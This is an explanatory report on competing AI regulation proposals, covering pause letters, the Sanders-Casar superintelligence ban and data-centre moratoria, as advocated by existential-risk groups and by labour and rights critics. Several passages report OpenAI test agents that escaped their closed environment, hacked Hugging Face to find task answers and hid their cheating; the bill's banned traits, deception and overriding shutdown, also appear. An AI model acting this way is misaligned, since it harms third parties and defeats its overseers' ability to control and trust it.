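# AI regulation: what existential-risk advocates and labour and human-rights critics propose, and where they conflict

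## The two groups and the 2023 dispute over a pause

Since 2023 two groups outside government have pressed for binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Existential-risk advocates are people and organisations that want regulation mainly to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Labour and human-rights critics are researchers, unions and rights groups that want it mainly to stop harms that AI companies and their customers cause now, for instance to the workers who filter a chatbot's output or the artists whose work companies copied to train it. Many people in each group share some of the other group's worries.

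The two groups' best-known clash was in March 2023, over a proposed pause, a temporary halt that ends after a set time or once stated conditions are met. Many of the demands each group now makes of legislators date from the few weeks around that dispute.

### What a large language model is, and what each group fears from it

The dispute concerned large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defined a language model as a system trained to estimate how likely a word or character is, given the text around it. Developers start with an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the web. The model guesses a missing word, and the training program compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that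 produce its guesses, to make the next guess slightly better. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can write fluent prose by predicting one word after another. The paper listed Google's BERT (2019) as having 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) as having 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. Companies usually also pay people to rate or filter the output, and train the model further on their judgments.

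Existential-risk advocates start from the fact that no engineer writes the rules by which such a model answers, and that reading those rules off billions of numbers is very hard. They worry less about today's chatbots than about superintelligence, AI that would substantially exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system like that might pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. ControlAI, a campaign group, argues that because nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans, building it successfully would risk extinction. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts. Nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would in the long run cause human extinction or something about as bad. The survey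 establishes that the fear is common among specialists, but not that the 10% is right, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

Labour and human-rights critics start with the companies and the people the technology is used on. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that models absorb stereotypes from web text and repeat them at scale, that extremists could mass-produce recruitment messages, and that attackers can extract personal information more easily from larger models than from smaller ones. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The critics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", also comes from their 2021 paper, and describes a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Models have become far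 more capable since then, but few of these harms depend on weak models. A more capable model can still leak a home address, and an employer can still use it to monitor staff.

### Who belongs to each group

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the oldest of the existential-risk groups, began more than twenty years ago by working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. MIRI now holds that nobody is on track to solve that problem before companies build superintelligence. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades. FLI is younger, and Fortune (2023) reported that its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in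 San Francisco, combines research with advocacy.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) called for a worldwide pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. ControlAI, another campaign group, wants a global ban on superintelligence with no end date. It has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

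The labour and human-rights critics include the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to do AI research outside the large technology companies, and the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the power of those companies. Amnesty International campaigns against facial recognition by police, among other uses of AI, and European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, lobbies the institutions of the European Union. Union federations are the largest bodies in this group by membership, and the AFL-CIO is the main one in the United States. In 2026 it joined some forty organisations in a letter to Congress, among them the service employees' union, the Writers Guild of America West and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The signers warned that AI at work puts employees at risk of discrimination and loss of privacy,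 and asked for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026).

### The pause letter and the reply

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. FLI published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 28 March, though the letter is dated 22 March. More than 1,100 people had signed by that night, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The total has since reached 31,810.

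FLI called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

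The signatories' concerns were broader than the later argument about extinction suggests. They asked whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity. Besides the pause, they called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm and funding for safety research. Their first reference for the risks of AI was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

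Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected within three days in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), though they agreed with a number of FLI's recommendations. The one they named was provenance and watermarking, which means recording where a piece of media came from or hiding a mark in it that identifies it as synthetic. They described this as a proposal from their 2021 paper, although the paper had only raised watermarking as a question for further work. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide how AI develops, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide it either.

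Most of the reply was hostile. Gebru and colleagues argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They traced such talk to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, and accused longtermists of ignoring actual harms. They also objected to a footnote in which FLI listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, pointing out that eugenics was a real and harmful practice.

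Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to document and disclose their training data and the architecture (network design) of their models. They also wanted those who build a system to answer for what it produces. Finally, they wanted the people most affected to have a say, and they listed these as migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering model outputs, artists, gig workers, and women under compulsory dress rules.

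The four authors also went too far in charging that FLI had addressed none of the ongoing harms. FLI had raised propaganda and job losses, and its call for liability comes close to the demand that builders answer for their systems' outputs. The charge was accurate on labour and data, since FLI's letter does not mention the people who filter a model's output or the artists and writers whose work companies use for training.

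The reply took no direct position on the pause. Gebru and colleagues rejected the idea that the only choice is how fast to develop AI, and wanted regulation to shape what companies build. But two years earlier they had asked whether ever larger models were necessary. Bender and colleagues had advised researchers to collect only as much data as they had the budget to document thoroughly, and a company that followed this advice would have trained smaller models. Both groups therefore had doubts about the race to build larger models, but they expected different harms from it.

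### The policy brief and the extinction statement

*Policymaking in the Pause*, which FLI published on 12 April, two weeks after the letter, made seven recommendations to governments: mandatory third-party auditing and certification, regulation of access to computational power, capable national AI agencies, liability for harm caused by AI, measures to prevent and track leaks of models, more public funding for technical safety research, and standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations. FLI conceded that governments might not do all of this in six months. On this account, the pause was meant to keep the technology from advancing while they worked.

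The brief also dealt with present harms at more length than the letter had. FLI wanted auditors to examine systems likely to affect people's rights, cited a credit-scoring program that discriminates against ethnic groups as an example of risk, and proposed that agencies keep records of incidents such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial-recognition error. However, none of the seven recommendations would require companies to publish their training data, and none sets conditions for the people who label or filter it, so the brief left those two points of the 31 March objection unanswered.

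The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but leaders of Meta did not. In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explained that it kept the statement short to open up discussion of the most severe risks and show how many experts took them seriously. It added in the press release that society must also address the harms people already feel.

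### Why two camps is a simplification

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 proposes no rule, so the head of an AI company could sign it and keep building. That is one reason to distinguish company leaders from campaigners, even when both talk about extinction. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran the kind of laboratory whose training runs FLI wanted to halt. ControlAI cites chief executives' warnings as evidence of the danger, but asks governments to ban the superintelligence their companies might build. The pause letter had already made the distinction between leaders and campaigners less clear. The philosopher Mark Alfano, commenting on the Daily Nous report, found it "a bit rich" that people building or funding such systems wanted to pause them. He thought the real danger was loss of control to the ultra-wealthy, including Musk, a worry much closer to that of the labour and human-rights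 critics.

The campaigners also disagree among themselves. Some have asked for a six-month pause on training, others for a halt of several decades. ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on data centres because it does not think they deal with superintelligence.

Unions divide over AI by trade. "There is no single voice for labor," the labour scholar Arthur Wheaton says in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). The article reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data-centre construction, which brings their members work. The Teamsters, who represent drivers, want to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless a human safety operator is aboard. The AFL-CIO is lobbying state legislatures to stop AI from monitoring workers and from making health-care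 decisions without human oversight.

Some people and organisations belong to both groups. In October 2023, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter on licensing that addressed both present and future harms. The overlap was much larger by March 2026, when FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) together with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, signed as an individual. The declaration's 33 principles include data rights, legal liability for developers, a ban on AI monopolies, and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026) reported in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the participants wrote the text in a series of workshops and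 ratified it in New Orleans.

A union's endorsement of all 33 principles at once shows little about which ones it would spend money or votes on. DAIR, AI Now, Amnesty International and European Digital Rights are also not among the endorsing organisations. Still, support has gone both ways. In May 2026, FLI added its name to the letter about workers that the Economic Policy Institute and the unions had sent to Congress.

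In late 2026, legislators are choosing among these demands while federal and state governments dispute which of them may regulate AI. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and his administration has since proposed a national framework that the Economic Policy Institute and its co-signers warned would severely curtail those laws. Meanwhile, the AFL-CIO is asking states to pass more AI laws, and building unions are working with OpenAI to keep data-centre construction going.

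## Pausing or banning the development of more powerful models

Since 2023, campaigners and legislators have proposed four main kinds of halt to AI development. These differ in what would stop, for how long, and under what conditions work could resume. Two of them set a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end the halt |
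|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No formal test |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| MIRI staff's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A way to develop AI without the catastrophic risks |
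| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: the ban | Superintelligence, and systems with any of six warning traits | Permanently | A new law |
| The same bill: the pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | No fixed length | A fully staffed federal AI department with clear rules |

FLI's 2023 letter was the mildest of these, and no leading laboratory stopped training because of it. In October 2025 FLI organised a much shorter statement, whose signers asked for a ban on superintelligence with no end date. They did not mention the size of training runs, so a developer could keep building models larger than GPT-4 as long as they fell short of superintelligence.

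Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the signers also included five Nobel laureates and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. In a poll released with the statement, 30% of US adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Transformer disclosed that its publisher receives money from FLI. The signers did not say who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support counts as strong.

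MIRI's staff went into far more detail in their draft treaty, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the treaty would prohibit training even that 2023 model again. Because governments that distrust each other need a way to detect secret training runs, owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and keep it where inspectors can check what it is being used for. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications.

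### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its definition of superintelligence became narrower between those dates. At the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as an AI system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the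 disempowerment of humanity.

A ban on superintelligence alone might apply only after somebody had built it, so the bill would also ban systems that show signs of approaching it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more of them: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with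 even one of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

Besides these permanent bans, the bill would pause advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is about half the estimated number used to train GPT-4, so the pause would apply to the next frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) from any leading company. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, as well as its approval to release a model.

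The length of the pause would therefore depend on politics. Congress would have to fund the department, and a president would have to nominate people to run it. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by issuing weak rules, and a Congress that withheld the money could make it last for years.

Individuals who violate or try to get round the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court or regulator dissolves the firm. Reason pointed out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A manager who knew that a model probably had one of the six traits and carried on anyway could be guilty without intending to build such a model. The department would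 also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

### Whether the ban covers models already on sale

Under the wording of 3 September, a leading chatbot of late 2026 would count as a superintelligence, and selling it would be illegal, unless "human" means the best expert in each field. The wording requires only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The chatbot can translate between dozens of languages, write and repair software, summarise contracts and solve university mathematics problems at least as well as an average adult. Roll Call notes that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI beyond "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning. By that usage, the sponsors' first definition would have banned artificial general intelligence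 too.

The wording in the introduced bill is harder to meet because a system must outperform humans in most domains. Whether it does depends on how a court counts domains, and there is no agreed list of human cognitive abilities. If the court counted written tasks that take an hour or two, the chatbot would probably qualify. If it gave equal weight to learning a trade on the job or running a small business for a year, the chatbot might not. It matters just as much which humans the system is compared with, since a system can outperform nearly everyone on tax law and still do worse than a good tax lawyer.

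Much of this argument is unnecessary because a system needs only one of the listed precursor characteristics to be illegal. According to Reason, the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed characteristics. Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories have already developed. An incident that Sanders had cited also supports that reading. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described how, during a safety test, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their task. They also tried to hide their cheating. A prosecutor could cite both the hacking and the attempt at concealment.

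Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that the technology could bring "medical breakthroughs". He is right about the pause, which has a size threshold. But the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, applies to any system that displays one, and a fairly small model can mislead its user. A future department could interpret "deceive humans" narrowly, for instance as deliberately deceiving the people who supervise the system, but developers facing prison would want that limit written into the law.

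In November 2026 Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win some Republican support. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A narrower law would spare most current products, but it would still have to set a limit on how much AI can help with AI research, since programmers at every large laboratory already use models to write code.

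### The case for a pause, premise by premise

Advocates of a pause argue that companies are making models more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face provide evidence about control, because they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

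Some officials reject the claim outright. According to Transformer, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" in the same month as the 2025 statement. That accusation is less convincing now that OpenAI has lost control of its own test.

A more serious objection is that researchers learn to control powerful models partly by studying them, and some faults may appear only in the next generation. Advocates can answer that researchers do not yet understand the existing models, so they would have plenty to study during a pause. This answer works for a halt on new training, but less well for the Sanders-Casar bill, because its ban on possessing systems with precursor traits could, read literally, take the existing models away from researchers.

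Advocates also argue that a government can lift a pause that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo human extinction. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path, as quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

Delay also causes irreversible losses. If AI does produce the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for, some patients will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Advocates have to show that the benefit of a pause outweighs such losses. If p is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, q the probability with one, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the loss from the delay, a pause is worth having when (p − q) × L is greater than C. Most of the public argument is about p and L, but the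 case depends heavily on how much a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 10% with or without a pause, p − q is zero and the pause achieves nothing, however large L is. If a pause lowers it from 10% to 9%, a large enough L justifies a long delay.

A halt must be enforceable. MIRI's proposed treaty relies on large training runs being hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute, and a developer can improve a finished model by giving it more time to reason or by running many copies together. A limit that stops dangerous models today may therefore fail to stop them in a few years. MIRI's staff believe their treaty would work if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge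 that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Traits such as deception are even harder to police than compute, because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers.

In 2023 FLI wanted laboratories to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols. A sceptic could reply that competing companies would use it to refine their methods and buy chips, then start much larger training runs on the day it ended. A fixed end date encourages this because a company only has to wait. Later proposals partly dealt with the problem by tying the end of the halt to a result, such as scientific consensus or a working regulator. But that result may never come, and the pause would then become a ban without anyone having voted for one.

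### The critics' objection: speed and direction

Labour and human-rights critics can accept all these premises and still find a pause inadequate. In their March 2023 reply to FLI, Gebru and colleagues argued that the race towards larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They saw it as a series of decisions that companies make for profit. A pause postpones those decisions, but the same companies will make them when it ends. They will have the same investors and the same reasons to use artists' work without paying and to hire people for low pay to filter disturbing text.

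The objection is about what companies build and for whom. The same model could run software that nurses helped to design to reduce their paperwork, or software that times how long each nurse spends with a patient. A limit on the size or speed of training would apply equally to both, even though they would affect nurses very differently. FLI wrote about giving society time to adapt to the disruption AI would cause, while Gebru and colleagues wanted "machines that work for us" and objected to rearranging society so that machines can process it.

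Gebru and colleagues also objected to who would make the decisions. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left laboratories and outside experts to write the safety protocols, while Gebru and colleagues wanted the people most affected to have a say. The 2025 condition of "strong public buy-in" partly meets this demand, since it gives the public something like a veto. But a national majority can support a technology whose harms fall on a small group, or on contractors in another country who have no vote.

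A halt on new training also leaves every existing system in use. That makes sense for people who fear a future model, but the labour and human-rights critics object to systems that companies have already deployed, so a halt would address little of their complaint.

### The first day of a pause for three people

Suppose the United States pauses training runs above 10^25 operations. A content moderator at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi reads violent and sexual text from a chatbot and marks what it should not have written. Her workload, pay and access to counselling would at first stay the same, because the chatbot is still on sale. Later in the year she may get fewer shifts, because her employer's client no longer needs people to rate answers for its next model.

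A pause on training models with more than 10^25 operations would do little for an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator trained on pictures from the web, including hers. Her former clients could still use the generator for book covers, and its developer would not have to pay her, ask her permission or tell her which of her drawings it copied. Developers could also keep copying the work she publishes from now on, because they can train a good image generator with far fewer operations than the pause allows.

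A pause on developing more powerful models would not by itself stop companies from using existing systems. For example, a company might use software to rank job applicants, and the software might give a woman a low score because she spent two years out of work caring for her father. If nobody at the company read her application, she would be rejected with no explanation and nobody to appeal to, whether or not a pause was in force.

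The Sanders-Casar bill could change more for all three, through its ban on precursor traits rather than any rule about wages, copying or hiring. If the chatbot's underlying model can hack into computers, its developer would have to withdraw the model. The moderator would then have nothing left to filter and would probably lose their job. If the ranking software ran on the same model, the vendor would have to switch to a weaker one, which might treat the applicant better or worse. The illustrator would gain only if her clients' image generator depended on the withdrawn model.

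### The advocates' reply

FLI never offered the pause as a complete programme, and asked for other rules alongside it. A legislature that halts the largest training runs can also pass a law on hiring software, and the halt does not make that law any harder to draft. On this view, the example of the three workers shows that they need other laws as well, but it does not show that a pause is a mistake.

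Advocates can add that a halt would also protect the illustrator, the job applicant and the moderator from the next model. The illustrator, who has lost half her commissions, could lose the rest to a better system, and the job the applicant wanted could disappear. Laws on how employers use software would not stop an employer from replacing its whole staff. Human extinction would kill all three people, and preventing it is advocates' main reason for putting the halt first.

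The move from a pause to a prohibition also partly answers the objection about the direction of AI development. In 2023 FLI asked laboratories to wait, whereas the 2025 statement asked that nobody build a particular kind of machine unless the public wants it. Such a prohibition would limit what companies build, but it would not settle what they should build instead or who should benefit.

Sanders has tried to deal with that in separate legislation. In June 2026, as Fortune reported, he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His case for the superintelligence ban also draws on the critics' complaint about power. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, describes the people the bill would stop as "AI oligarchs". Even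 so, the wealth fund would share out AI's profits but leave the moderator's working conditions unchanged.

### Acting alone or only with other countries

People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether the United States should stop development before China does. MIRI designed its treaty for a coalition led by the two countries. Sanders and Casar would halt American development at once, and direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

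The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also warns about superintelligence, did not endorse the bill. Roll Call quoted its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, as saying that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier Steinhauser had called on Presidents Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

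The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, also opposed the bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objected to a permanent ban by one country. He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and repeated his 2023 call to the Senate for an AI agency. He was reacting to the early summary, but the bill that followed would still impose a permanent, unilateral ban.

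Marcus's distinction between a temporary and a permanent halt matters for the argument about China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, the United States could pause for a shorter time than the lead lasts and still be ahead when it resumed. A permanent ban would outlast any lead, so it needs either an agreement with China or the belief that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it first. Sanders's supporters inside the companies tend to hold that belief or something near it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Endorsements like his are unlikely to be enough in a Republican-controlled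 Congress, where Fortune gives the bill little chance of passing.

The heads of the companies have mostly made their support conditional on others doing the same, which requires nothing of them until others act. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collected several of their statements from early 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development, provided that other countries did so too.

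Anthropic later took limited steps on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

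The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but it suggests that a halt may gain little if it covers only one stage of one company's work. It is also an argument for the wider scope of MIRI's treaty, which would restrict research as well as training.

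Amodei has also proposed legislation to slow the whole industry, which drew a similar complaint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the law would still allow dangerous progress. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders had rejected merely slowing down when he introduced his bill in September, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff does not just "ease up on the gas pedal".

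## Stopping the construction of data centres

Five months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill against superintelligence, Sanders proposed to slow AI by stopping the construction of data centres, which are warehouses of servers, chips and networking equipment. AI companies use the largest ones, which the industry calls hyperscale, to train models and run them for customers. A halt on construction limits the land, power and water that AI companies can use, but does not restrict what they train in the data centres they already have.

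Much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Department of Energy finding that data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced their bill on 25 March 2026. She introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Senate text, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading one, until Congress had passed further laws.

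The moratorium would apply to any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also apply to any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, about the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if the site has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Owners could keep running existing data centres, but replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade.

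The conditions for lifting the moratorium concern AI itself as well as data centres. Federal officials would have to review AI products before release and approve only those that are safe and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and make AI companies share their wealth with the public. Any later data centre could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. It would have to create union jobs, and people living nearby could reject it. Even then, the moratorium would continue until one of the new laws expressly ended it.

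No country has a law that reliably prevents technology from displacing workers, so if Congress took that condition literally, the halt could last indefinitely. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions would work as political pressure, by giving companies that wanted to build again a reason to support laws they might otherwise fight.

Sanders drew on both groups' fears to justify the bill. Its findings quote FLI's pause letter, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also quote Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and describe a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. His office said the aim was "to ensure the safety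 of humanity". In the same announcement, Ocasio-Cortez talked about rising electricity bills, sexual deepfakes and immigration officers using AI for surveillance.

### Local moratoria and the November ballots

Local governments acted while the federal bill was pending. According to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had passed moratoria by March. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, though slowing AI was not among her stated aims. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) explains that the order pauses permits for up to a year for sites drawing 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect electricity customers, the environment, the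 grid and communities.

AI Now has supplied much of the guidance for local campaigns. It worked with community organisers to write the North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit, which contains sample legal language for local, state and federal rules. Local Progress, an organisation for local elected officials, adapted the toolkit for its members. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) argues that technology companies count on quick approvals, before a town has assessed the costs, and that strict permitting removes this advantage. Officials first have to recognise that an application is for a data centre. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, has warned its towns that developers may describe one vaguely as "light industrial".

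On 19 October, AI Now co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of the state moratorium. Two weeks later, voters across the country sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026).

AI Now concluded that voters had rejected "the AI buildout". The results are strong evidence that people do not want these buildings nearby, but weaker evidence of what they think about AI. The measures were on the ballot in places where data centres were already contentious, and a resident can vote against a data centre because of its noise or water use without objecting to AI. The same caution applies to a poll in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a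 data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress, by contrast, passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) within a month of the vote. The act makes it easier to build power lines, pipelines and many other projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and President Trump signed it on 3 December.

On 13 November, in *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), AI Now called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It argued that the bill would preempt, or override, the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over technology companies, and would speed up data-centre construction in exchange for token protection of electricity customers.

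The objection about overriding other authorities is well founded for power lines. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center* (2026), which supports the law, says that a developer of a high-voltage line previously needed approval from every state the line crossed. Federal regulators could override a state only within designated corridors. According to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026), the new law extends that power beyond the corridors. A state can therefore no longer count on blocking a line that would supply data centres.

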